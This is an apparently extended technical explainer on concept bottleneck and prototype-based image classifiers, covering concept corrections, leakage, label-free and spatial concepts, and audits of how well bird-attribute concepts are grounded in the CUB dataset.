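| Joint, with *λ* = 0.01 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3%, from linear models fitted to its activations afterwards |

Joint training came closest to the ordinary network because it can adjust the concept scores to help identify the species. This also lets the scores carry information about the species that isn't part of the concepts, a problem called leakage.

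### Correcting a concept

Because the category depends only on the concept scores, a user can change a score and see what the model would have answered. Take an invented model that separates two similar birds, A and B, by three concepts. Its last step is linear, and a positive result means A:

score = 2.0 × striped chest + 1.0 × white throat − 1.5 × warm eyebrow − 1.0

For one photograph, the predicted concept scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The total is 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.45 − 1.0 = −0.35, so the model answers B. A birdwatcher sees stripes on the chest and corrects the first score to 1. The total becomes 2.0 + 0.9 − 0.45 − 1.0 = 1.45, and the answer changes to A without retraining.

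A user can also use the weights to see which concepts are worth checking. Correcting the eyebrow from 0.3 to 0 would raise the original total to 0.10, just enough to change the answer, while correcting the throat from 0.9 to 1 would leave it at −0.25.

These corrections change the model's scores without changing the bird. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee arthritis. If swelling often accompanies severe arthritis, correcting the model's score for swelling can improve its prediction, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis. Likewise, the weight of 2.0 on "striped chest" doesn't show that stripes are a diagnostic trait of species A.

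To test interventions on CUB in 2020, the researchers simulated an expert who answered from the dataset's labels. They corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour replaced the scores for every possible wing colour, and they did not correct attributes of parts that weren't visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the expert had corrected several groups of attributes in random order. The independently trained model benefited most because its category predictor had learned from true attribute labels. Part of its advantage also came from the sequential and joint models passing on unbounded logits instead of probabilities, which meant the researchers had to choose values to stand for "present" and "absent". A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the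 joint model that used logits.

The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake, and because every photograph of a species has the same labels, so each answer described the species more than the individual bird. The knee X-rays are a better test, since their labels described individual patients. Correcting two of ten concepts there reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. However, when joint training gave the concepts too little weight, replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones made the model slightly worse.

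Koh and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck made the model less dependent on backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Each species appeared in one kind of place during training, such as a forest path, and in a shuffled one at test time. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each concept, so "black wing" appears against many backgrounds in training and is harder to confuse with any one of them. The bottleneck's concept predictor is still a neural network that receives the whole image, and its concept error was about 7%, twice that on the original photographs.

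### When the list of concepts is incomplete

If two species differ only in the colour of their legs, and leg colour is missing from the list, a strict bottleneck can't separate them. Concept embedding models, a design from 2022, address this by representing each concept with a vector instead of a single number. For every image, the network computes one vector *e*⁺ for the concept's presence and another, *e*⁻, for its absence. It then mixes them according to the probability *p* that the concept is present:

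*e* = *p e*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *e*⁻

A user corrects the concept by setting *p* to 1 or 0. Two birds with striped chests can have different vectors, so the vectors can pass on details that the label omits.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps by cutting CUB's attributes from 112 to 22, and those of the second version of Animals with Attributes (AwA2) from 85 to 9. The paper's model, Res-SCBM, adds 20 unlabelled variables to the bottleneck. The table shows accuracy before any correction.

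| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict yes-or-no concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear model given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The last column shows that the extra capacity makes the explanation less complete. Even when given the correct values of all nine attributes, a linear model identifies only 76.2% of the animals. Concept embeddings reach 91.9%, so much of their success must come from information other than whether those attributes are present. A user who reads only the nine names will miss that information.

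Unlabelled variables can also make corrections useless. If the user corrects "striped chest" but the variables still reflect a plain chest, the model receives contradictory information. Res-SCBM therefore learns how concepts and variables vary together, and adjusts the variables after a correction. With one concept *c* and one variable *u*, the adjustment is

change in *u* = [cov(*u*, *c*) / var(*c*)] × change in *c*

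If the variance is 2 and the covariance is 1, raising the concept's logit from −2 to 2 raises the variable by 0.5 × 4 = 2. Training also penalises answers that are still wrong after the user has corrected every concept. On the shortened CUB list, correcting every concept then raised accuracy above 90%.

The penalty matters more as the number of unlabelled variables grows. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 variables and left out the penalty, correcting the concepts hardly affected classification accuracy, although the model predicted the concepts about as well as before. Concept accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the concepts influence the answer. A useful test before relying on such a model is to correct some concepts and see whether the predicted category changes.

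### When nobody has labelled the concepts

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive. Label-free bottleneck models, introduced in 2023, instead use a language model to propose a list of attributes and the vision-language model CLIP to score how well each training image matches each attribute. The bottleneck layer then learns to reproduce CLIP's scores from the activations of an existing network. Its loss cubes both sets of scores before comparing them across the training images, which gives strong matches more influence.

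This removes the need for labelling but makes the concepts depend on CLIP. A unit named "hooked beak" learns to detect whatever CLIP associates with those words, which may include other features of birds of prey.

Wang, Li and colleagues also do without words in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. Their model, BotCL, learns a fixed number of concepts along with the categories. Training favours concepts that look consistent across images and differ from one another, and it encourages photographs of the same species to have similar concept scores. On CUB, BotCL reached 74.0% accuracy with 50 concepts, compared with 73.1% for the ordinary network. The user has to work out what each concept represents. For a yellow-headed blackbird, one concept highlighted the head. When Wang and colleagues switched it off and searched for the images with the most similar remaining scores,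 more black-headed birds appeared, which supports reading the concept as "yellow head".

### Tying concepts to places in the image

A score for "striped chest" doesn't show whether the model found the stripes on the chest. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) adds locations to a label-free model. The method draws a red circle at each of 49 positions on a training image, and CLIP scores each circled version against every description. The circle directs CLIP's score towards what is inside it. The bottleneck layer learns to reproduce the resulting grid of scores for each description. The model then pools each grid into one number, and a linear step uses these numbers to choose the category.

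The user can then select a region and list the concepts found there, or change a concept in that region alone. In one case the model labelled a traffic light "parking meter", and the grids showed mostly sign-related concepts over the lights. Raising the concepts "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the answer. The explanation still didn't entirely make sense, because a still photograph can't show the ability to change color.

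Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, instead force each concept into a small area. During training, their method finds the position (*a*, *b*) where the concept is strongest and multiplies its activation at every position (*u*, *v*) by

*m*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−[(*u* − *a*)² + (*v* − *b*)²] / 2*σ*²)

The width *σ* starts large and shrinks, so the model has time to learn the categories before the restriction tightens. At *σ* = 1, an activation two squares from the peak keeps 13.5% of its strength. This suits a beak better than "grassland" or "furry skin", two concepts in the researchers' illustration. Confining a concept to one area also doesn't ensure that the area is the right one.

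### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

A language model may propose concepts that the photographs don't show or that don't help separate the categories. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead derives concepts from a trained classifier. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the classifier's activations, and GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each feature after comparing ten images that activate it with ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images as having or lacking the named concept, and a new bottleneck layer learns from these labels. For CUB, this produced 278 concepts at about $0.16 each, or roughly $45 in all.

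The bottleneck uses a new layer instead of the autoencoder's features, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature represents. If a feature mainly responds to a pose but GPT-4.1 calls it "striped belly", the new layer still learns from images labelled for stripes. This makes the concept's name more accurate but moves the model further from the original classifier.

Their concepts were easier to predict. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the new model averaged 90.0% on CUB, compared with 62.0% for a model whose concept list came from a language model. However, each model was judged against its own automatic labels, so part of the difference may reflect how well the two labelling systems worked.

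*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also finds features before naming them, but in CLIP, and uses language models to reject candidates that describe the background. This rule is reasonable for building a new classifier, but if it were used to explain an existing one, it would remove the evidence that a wolf classifier relied on snow.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

A bottleneck model can look more accurate simply because each decision draws on more concepts. De Santis and colleagues therefore count the contributing concepts. For each image and category, they multiply each concept's logit by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three add up to 9.5 out of 10, so the count is 3.

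The number of concepts a model can use has a large effect on accuracy. In Benou and Riklin Raviv's comparison, the original label-free model reached 74.3% on CUB. When De Santis and colleagues limited it to an average of five contributing concepts, it reached 58.1%, while their own model reached 73.7%. The table compares recent bottleneck models with ordinary networks from the same studies.

| Bottleneck model | CUB: bottleneck | CUB: ordinary | ImageNet: bottleneck | ImageNet: ordinary |
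|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), few concepts per category | 74.4% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), no such limit | 76.2% | 76.7% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Wan and colleagues (2025) | 76.1% | 76.7% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| De Santis and colleagues (2026), five contributing concepts | 73.7% | 76.7% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Marcou and colleagues (2026) | 71.8% | 68.6% | not tested | not tested |

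On CUB, most of these models are 0.5 to 3 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. The bottleneck in the last row is more accurate, but the ordinary network it was compared with was much weaker than the others, so this is poor evidence that concepts improve accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the underlying network. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 77% to 80% on ImageNet across different networks for a bottleneck with 3,545 concepts.

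### Comparing parts with learned examples

Some details are easier to point to than to name. ProtoPNet, a classifier from 2019, learns a set of prototypes for each species, which are vectors that represent typical parts. It compares each prototype with the activations at every position in a new photograph. If *d* is the distance between the two vectors, the similarity score is

similarity = max over positions of ln[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)]

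The small constant *ε* keeps the score finite when the match is exact. With *ε* = 0.0001, a squared distance of 4 gives a score of 0.2, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and an exact match gives 9.2. For each species, a linear step then multiplies the scores by weights and adds up the results.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch activations from a training photograph of the same species. It can then explain a classification by showing a crop of that photograph next to the matching part of the new image, as in "this wing resembles that wing". ProtoPNet needs species labels but no concept labels.

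ProtoTree, from 2021, arranges prototypes in a decision tree, like the identification key in a field guide. Each fork holds one prototype, and its "present" branch gets a weight of exp(−*d*), where *d* is the distance from the prototype to the nearest image patch. If *d* is 0.1, the "present" branch gets about 90% of the weight and the "absent" branch gets the rest. So the lack of a red wing patch can count as evidence, and the user can follow a single path from the first fork to a species.

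A crop leaves some of the same ambiguity as a heatmap, since a wing could match in colour, texture or shape. One way to find out is to change only the colour or only the texture of the prototype's photograph and measure how much the similarity falls.

### When a match does not look like one

The distance *d* compares activations rather than how the image parts look. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that ProtoPNet's matches could change after deliberate changes to an image that were too faint for a person to notice, and even after ordinary JPEG compression. In tests with HIVE, a 2022 framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants rated how similar the matched parts looked, and their ratings often differed from the models' scores. A user who sees two crops side by side may therefore wrongly assume that the model matched them for a visible reason.

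Matches can also be poor because the activations at one position reflect pixels elsewhere in the image. *ProtoQuant* (2026) measures this by altering the pixels outside the highlighted region and recording how much the similarity falls. If the similarity drops from 2.4 to 1.2, the highlighted wing does not account for the whole match. It also records whether the highlighted region moves when the background changes, and whether prototypes of other species become more active than the original one.

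Adding compressed and slightly altered copies of the training images to the training data can make the scores more stable. PIP-Net (2023) trains the network to assign the same prototype to a patch in two altered versions of an image, so that prototypes represent properties that the alterations don't change.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) selects stored examples to suit each new image. On five datasets, these examples resembled the input more closely than those of the best earlier method, by an average of 17%. This figure comes from two automatic measures of visual similarity, one of which, LPIPS, itself compares a network's activations. The result is encouraging, but people still need to judge the pairs, since the original problem was that a network's measure of similarity did not match human judgment.

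### Letting each species search the image

INTR avoids stored examples. In this model, which Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, each species has its own learned query, a vector that determines how much attention each patch of the image receives. The attention weights add up to 1. INTR uses them to average the patches, and scores every species' average with the same vector *w*. In a simplified version with one attention step, the logit is

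logit(species) = Σ *s*(*n*) × *α*(species, *n*)

where *s*(*n*) is a score for patch *n* that is the same for all species, and *α* is the attention that the species' query gives to that patch. Suppose three patches, on the wing, the back and a branch, have scores of 3, 1 and 0. If species A gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its logit is 2.3. If species B gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its logit is 0.9.

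Since the patch scores are shared, species A can score highest only if its attention is distributed differently. Paul and colleagues use this argument to answer earlier findings that changing a network's attention weights need not change its prediction. The argument is exact for the simplified version, but the full model has several layers in which the queries also exchange information, so the last layer's attention map may leave out part of the process.

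INTR uses several sets of attention weights, called heads, which can focus on different details. Each head tended to mark the same detail across correctly classified photographs of the painted bunting, but this pattern did not hold in a misclassified one. When INTR was run on only a few similar species, such as butterflies that mimic one another, its attention shifted to finer differences, some of which biologists had identified.

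*PROMPT-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025) adds a vector for each species to a pretrained vision transformer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It scores every species with the same shared vector because, in an ordinary classifier, all the patches can carry the same general information about the species, and separate weights for each species can then read it wherever the network attends. With one shared vector, a simplified version of the model would give every species the same score if the patches were identical, so it has to find patches that differ.

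To find the most important heads, Prompt-CAM blurs one head at a time, replacing its attention with equal attention to every patch, and recalculates the species' score. It keeps blurring the head that lowers the score least until the classification becomes wrong. The heads left unblurred just before that point are enough for the correct answer. This test is stronger evidence than the attention maps alone because it changes the computation and measures the result.

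Users can also restrict the comparison to two species, which changes the scores and the ranking of the heads. To find traits that separate whole groups, they can give every species in a group the same label and train a new set of vectors. Those vectors should then respond to traits that the group's members share, like the traits used in the steps of an identification key. *CARE* (2026), a successor to Prompt-CAM, penalises heads that duplicate one another or spread over too much of the image. It also uses a second network during training to improve accuracy, but that network has no part in the final decision.

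These maps have the same main limitation as heatmaps. For a red-winged blackbird, a researcher would still have to edit the red wing patch to learn whether the model relies on its colour or its shape.

### Building a new model or explaining an existing one

A bottleneck model is a good choice when experts already agree on the relevant concepts and will want to correct the model's mistakes, as with the plumage marks in a bird guide or the signs of arthritis on an X-ray. Koh and colleagues found that training a model on such concepts works better than looking for them afterward in an ordinary network. On CUB, their bottleneck models predicted attributes with an average F1 score of 0.92, while linear models fitted to an ordinary network's activations reached 0.77. A concept direction in an ordinary network also gives no reliable way to change that concept alone.

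The quality of the labels affects how much the bottleneck helps. In a simplified linear setting with *k* concepts and *d* input numbers, Koh and colleagues proved that, as the training set grows, the excess error of independent training relative to direct training is at most

[(*k*/*d*) *σ*²(target) + *σ*²(concepts)] / [*σ*²(target) + *σ*²(concepts)]

Here *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the target or the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, and a noise variance of 1 for the target and 0.1 for the concepts, the limit is 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.10. If the concept labels are as noisy as the target, the limit rises to about 0.51. Real networks are not linear, but the experiments showed a similar pattern. On the X-rays, with concepts labelled by radiologists, a sequential bottleneck needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, where the original labels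 were noisy, there was no comparable reduction.

A new bottleneck model is less useful for explaining a classifier already in use. If the original network confuses malamutes with huskies, a second network that separates them by ear shape may not explain why, since it can be just as accurate while relying on different properties. Even the model of De Santis and colleagues, which keeps the original encoder, replaces the step that makes the decision. Concept vectors, extracted features and image edits suit this task better because they test the original network. Extraction is also the better starting point when the concept list may be incomplete, since a strict bottleneck can't use a trait that its designers left out.

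A bottleneck makes only the final step easy to read. A neural network still turns the photograph into a score for "striped chest", and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no systematic way to tell whether it learned to detect the stripes or something that usually appears with them.

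## Checking whether named concepts carry the decision

When a bottleneck model names a bird's species and lists "curved beak" as its main reason, the explanation can be wrong in two ways. The decision may bypass the concept score and use information the score doesn't express. Or the decision may depend on the score, but the score responds to something other than the beak, such as the pattern of the head. Correcting the score is unreliable in either case. If the score tracks the head, the category predictor has learned to treat a high value as evidence for species with that kind of head, so a birdwatcher who changes the score after looking at the beak supplies a number with a different meaning.

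Neither fault shows up in a model's accuracy. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew and colleagues, October 2026) checked for both in models trained on CUB. Faults in this dataset affect much of the field because it appears in 72 of 123 papers on bottleneck models, according to *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026).

### Labels that describe the species

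Most bottleneck models learn from labels that Koh and colleagues made by majority vote, which give every photograph of a species the same 112 answers. Saralajew and colleagues found that these answers matched the original annotations of each image for about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that crowd workers had marked as certain, about 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%, so the workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

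Some conflicts arise because a part is out of sight, such as legs hidden in grass. Others arise because the vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Workers also made mistakes. One described a bird's body and tail when only its head was visible. In about 65% of the conflicts, the worker had marked the attribute as present but the species label listed it as absent.

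A model that correctly labelled what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. The bottleneck models in the audit scored about 95%, so they must predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. In the extreme case, a model could recognise the species by any means, output that species' list of attributes, and reach 100% concept accuracy without ever using the beak.

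The concept embedding model in the audit came close to this. Its scores, rounded to yes or no, differed from the nearest species' list on an average of only 4 of the 112 concepts. By comparison, a typical photograph's annotations agree with its own species' list on 82% of the concepts, so they differ on about 20.

### How far the true concepts can go

To estimate how well the concepts alone identify a species, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees on the per-image annotations, without the images. The best result was 37.5%, from the neural network, while reported results for bottleneck models are commonly above 70%.

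The researchers treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than an upper limit. A single worker annotated each image, so the labels contain errors that limit any classifier trained on them. Yes-or-no labels also leave out detail. For example, two species may both have curved beaks, but one beak may curve much more than the other. A model that detects the degree of curvature could legitimately do better than the labels allow. The gap of more than 30 points therefore needs explaining, but doesn't prove a fault.

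### Testing for a bypass

One test for a bypass is to discard everything except the concept scores and train a new linear classifier on them. The bypass gap is

bypass gap = accuracy of the model − accuracy of the new classifier

The table shows results for a concept embedding model and a jointly trained bottleneck, each trained once on the species labels and once on the per-image annotations.

| Model | Labels | Model's accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores | Gap in points |
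|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings | Species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Concept embeddings | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | Species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

For the concept embedding model, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings recovered nearly all the missing accuracy, so the model bases part of its decision on information in the embeddings that a user reading the scores doesn't see. The joint bottleneck has no such embeddings. Its gap is smaller, and Saralajew and colleagues note that some of it may come from differences in how the two classifiers were trained.

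A larger problem is that the concept scores themselves must contain much of the information about the species. Even without a bypass, the scores of models trained on species labels identify almost 70% of the birds, far more than the true concepts do.

### How the species gets into the scores

To find out how species information gets into the concept scores, the researchers built a series of models that predicted concepts without training on species. They then used a linear classifier to measure how much information about the species they could recover from the scores. The models differed in how much of the image each feature could cover. An ordinary ResNet-50 can combine evidence from the whole image, while a BagNet restricts each feature to a small square patch.

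| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the scores contain roughly as much information about the species as the true concepts do. Most of the extra information in the ResNet-50's scores therefore seems to come from evidence spread across the image. The fall from 72% to 43% measures that extra information only approximately. A patch of 9 pixels may be too small to contain the curve of a beak, so some of the fall reflects poorer detection of the concepts. The researchers also acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

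Training on species also adds information to the concept scores, which helps the model name the bird but makes the scores less accurate as descriptions of it. When the 33-pixel model learned concepts and species together, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

The length of the activation vector is another route. An ordinary bottleneck computes the score for concept *i* as

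*s*(*i*) = *w*(*i*) · *z* = ‖*w*(*i*)‖ ‖*z*‖ cos *θ*(*i*)

where *θ*(*i*) is the angle between the activations *z* and the concept's weights *w*(*i*). Only the angle shows how well the image matches the concept, but in one standard model the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. A long activation vector pushed many concepts to their maximum at once. When the researchers fixed both lengths at 1, species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%.

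Predicting each concept from its own set of features, rather than all of them from one shared set, raised the species accuracy of the ResNet-50's scores from 65% to 72% and made the concepts more accurate too. This went against their other suspicion, that a shared set would let species information in.

### Looking for the beak

When a model is restricted to patches, each score can be traced to the patch that produced it. For concepts that the 33-pixel model predicted correctly, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether this patch lay within about 34 pixels of the matching body part in an image 224 pixels wide. They compared training on species labels with training on per-image annotations.

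| Part named in the concept | Found near the part, species labels | Found near the part, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When all images of a species shared the same concept labels, the model used the head to predict concepts about the wings, the tail and the rest of the body. This worked because any patch that identified the species also predicted every concept, and the head is the most distinctive part of many birds. Labeling each image separately weakened this shortcut, but the model still rarely found tails or legs.

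The 80% for heads and beaks is limited evidence that the model detects the named concepts. If the score for "striped wing" also peaks on the head, a peak there is weak evidence that the model detected the curve of a beak. A radius of 34 pixels will also often include the eye and crown.

The occlusion test, which works on any model, blurs the part named in a concept and measures how far the concept's score falls. It then does the same with a random area and an unrelated part. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by an average of 0.437, 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. The effect was much larger for parts of the head (0.755) than for other parts (0.135).

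In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by only 0.034, or 0.017 more than a random blur. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of these cases, so the score for "curved beak", for example, could barely move while the model's answer changed. The two models use different scales, so their drops aren't directly comparable, but each can be compared with the drop from that model's own random blurs.

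### When leakage is useful

A model without leakage can only be as accurate as its list of concepts allows. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary. With 22 of CUB's concepts, a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well.

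The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let *X* be the image, *Y* the category and *C* the true concepts. The model's representation of each concept has a part *A*(*i*), which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder *R*(*i*), which does not. *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is the information that the image adds about the category once the concepts are known. The conditions are

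sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

localisation: *I*(*Y*; *A*(*i*) | *R*(*i*), all other representations) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*(*i*) | all other concepts)

Sufficiency means that the remainders hold whatever the list of concepts leaves out. Localisation means that the useful information about "curved beak" is in the part that a correction changes, so the correction can work as intended.

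Neither condition guarantees that the category predictor will use the corrected part. Some leaky models in Espinosa Zarlenga's tests hardly responded to corrections until they were trained with a heavy penalty for errors made even when every concept was correct, much like Marcou and colleagues' penalty. The penalised model with 500 extra units also weighted the concepts much as the strict bottleneck did. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the penalty shared 2.0 with the strict one.

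This is a convincing case against rejecting every model that leaks, but a weaker defence of the explanation "curved beak", because none of these tests checks which part of the photograph produced the score. A model could respond properly to corrections and still predict a curved beak from the bird's crown. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be useful on CUB, but they want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

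### Putting numbers on leakage and grounding

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, collected a set of such measures in November 2026 and applied them to 11 designs. Their measure of leakage comes from Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For a predicted concept *c*(*i*), its true label *c*\*(*i*) and the category *y*, the concept-to-label leakage is

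CTL(*i*) = max{0, [*I*(*c*(*i*), *y*) − *I*(*c*\*(*i*), *y*)] / *H*(*y*)}

*H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the category, and *I* is how much knowing the concept reduces it. Suppose there are four equally common species, A to D, and only A and B have curved beaks. The uncertainty is 2 bits, and the true curved-beak label removes 1 by narrowing four species to two. If the model's curved-beak score is always 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D, it removes both bits because each species has a different score. The leakage is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces the leakage to zero.

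A model that worked like a lookup table would also have zero leakage by this measure, since its scores would match the species labels exactly. Low leakage therefore says nothing about grounding, which needs a measure of its own. The energy pointing score uses a heatmap for the concept and a mask *M* that equals 1 on the part and 0 elsewhere:

EPG = Σ *M*(*p*) *A*⁺(*p*) / Σ *A*⁺(*p*)

*A*⁺(*p*) is the heatmap's value at pixel *p*, with negative values set to zero. If the positive values add up to 10 and those on the beak add up to 4, the score is 40%.

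Alshami and colleagues tested six supervised models, which learn from concept labels. Three pass only yes-or-no concepts to the category predictor, and the other three pass numbers or vectors. The table compares them on CUB and on two collections with outlines of object parts. The last column gives the score a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image would get, estimated from the paper's average mask sizes.

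| Dataset | Ordinary network | Yes-or-no concepts | Numbers or vectors | Energy pointing score | Even heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73% | 72–73% | 70–74% | 26–40% | not estimated |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 9–10% | 71–75% | 11–17% | about 7% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 52–70% | 80–83% | 6–7% | about 5% |

PartImageNet gives the clearest example of leakage. It has 158 categories but only 40 concepts, such as "bird wing", and a classifier given the true concepts reaches about 12% accuracy. Models restricted to yes-or-no concepts do slightly worse. The other models exceed 70%, so most of their accuracy must come from information outside the 40 named concepts. Consistent with this, the leakage measure is near zero for yes-or-no concepts and higher for the rest.

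Grounding was poor throughout, even though most models predicted at least 95% of the concept labels correctly. On Pascal-Part, the heatmaps were hardly better at finding the right part than a uniform heatmap would be. The CUB scores look higher, but the mask sizes listed for CUB are those of whole birds. If the test used these masks, as seems likely, a score of 40% means that most of the evidence for a concept lay outside the bird.

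The score also depends heavily on the heatmap method. On CUB, the concept embedding model scored 29%, 40% and 68% under three different methods, which ranked the six models in almost unrelated orders. The score can reveal a gross failure but is a poor basis for choosing between two models.

The other five models are unsupervised, so there are no true labels to compare their concepts against. Alshami and colleagues instead test whether each concept looks like one thing. They take the 15 images that activate it most strongly, represent the highlighted regions with DINOv2's activations, and check whether the regions fall into separate clusters. On COCO photographs, 33% and 39% of concepts split into separate clusters in two models built on Matryoshka autoencoders, compared with 62% in a model with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 65% in the spatial model of Benou and Riklin Raviv. In a study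 with 45 people, this measure correlated at 0.51 with human judgments, compared with 0.18 for an older measure that relies on written descriptions. Concepts in all five models highlighted rather inconsistent regions across images, especially where the annotated parts were small.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

A more direct test of grounding is to change one attribute and keep the species the same. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 such images, covering 33 bird species and 768 combinations of species and attribute. An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images together, one of the altered blue jay and one of another bird for which the generator produced a yellow crown more easily. Early in generation, they averaged the two images wherever they were similar, then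 gradually let them diverge. For each combination, a vision-language model helped select the best 50 of 500 images, and people checked a sample.

The table shows how often each model detected the new attribute, how often it correctly left out the old one, and its concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute left out | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
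| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Concept embeddings | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100% | 79.4% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The figure for people on CUB is the agreement between individual annotations and the species' majority, so by that standard the first two models beat the people who labelled the data. Both models do far worse on the altered birds. The joint bottleneck still predicted a blue crown in almost half the images that no longer showed one.

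Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is somewhat harsh, since most attributes are absent from most birds and a conservative model will lean towards "absent". In the most extreme case, the network with separate concepts scored perfectly on leaving out the old attribute because it almost never reported anything. The two columns therefore have to be read together, and they strongly suggest that the species overrides the visible evidence. Training on per-image labels didn't help, as the independent bottleneck then detected 32.8% of the new attributes.

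Vision-language models, which supply the concepts for many label-free bottlenecks, had a similar weakness. When they had to choose one option from each group of attributes, such as all the crown colours, they picked the new attribute 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. They picked the old attribute 18% to 27% of the time, while people did so about 3% of the time.

### When the decisive concept is missing

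Nobody knows the complete list of relevant concepts for real birds. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing robots of two fictional types and writing the rule that separates them. Pointed feet, for example, make one type more likely. The training images contained six of the ten foot shapes. The concept list named those six shapes, as an annotator who had seen only the training images might, instead of using "pointed" and "flat".

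In the test, 40% of the robots had feet of an unfamiliar shape. All six foot concepts were correctly "absent" for these robots, so the model could not tell whether the feet were pointed. Even after the researchers corrected every concept, a standard bottleneck classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With "pointed feet" on the list of concepts, the figures were 91% and 93%.

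Three designs that pass on extra information did not solve the problem, and none of them beat an ordinary network's 88%. One design's embeddings did contain the missing property. A classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read it from the embeddings with 99% accuracy, but classifiers trained on robots with familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. This limits the case for benign leakage, since leaked information may be in a form that the model can't use on new kinds of animal.

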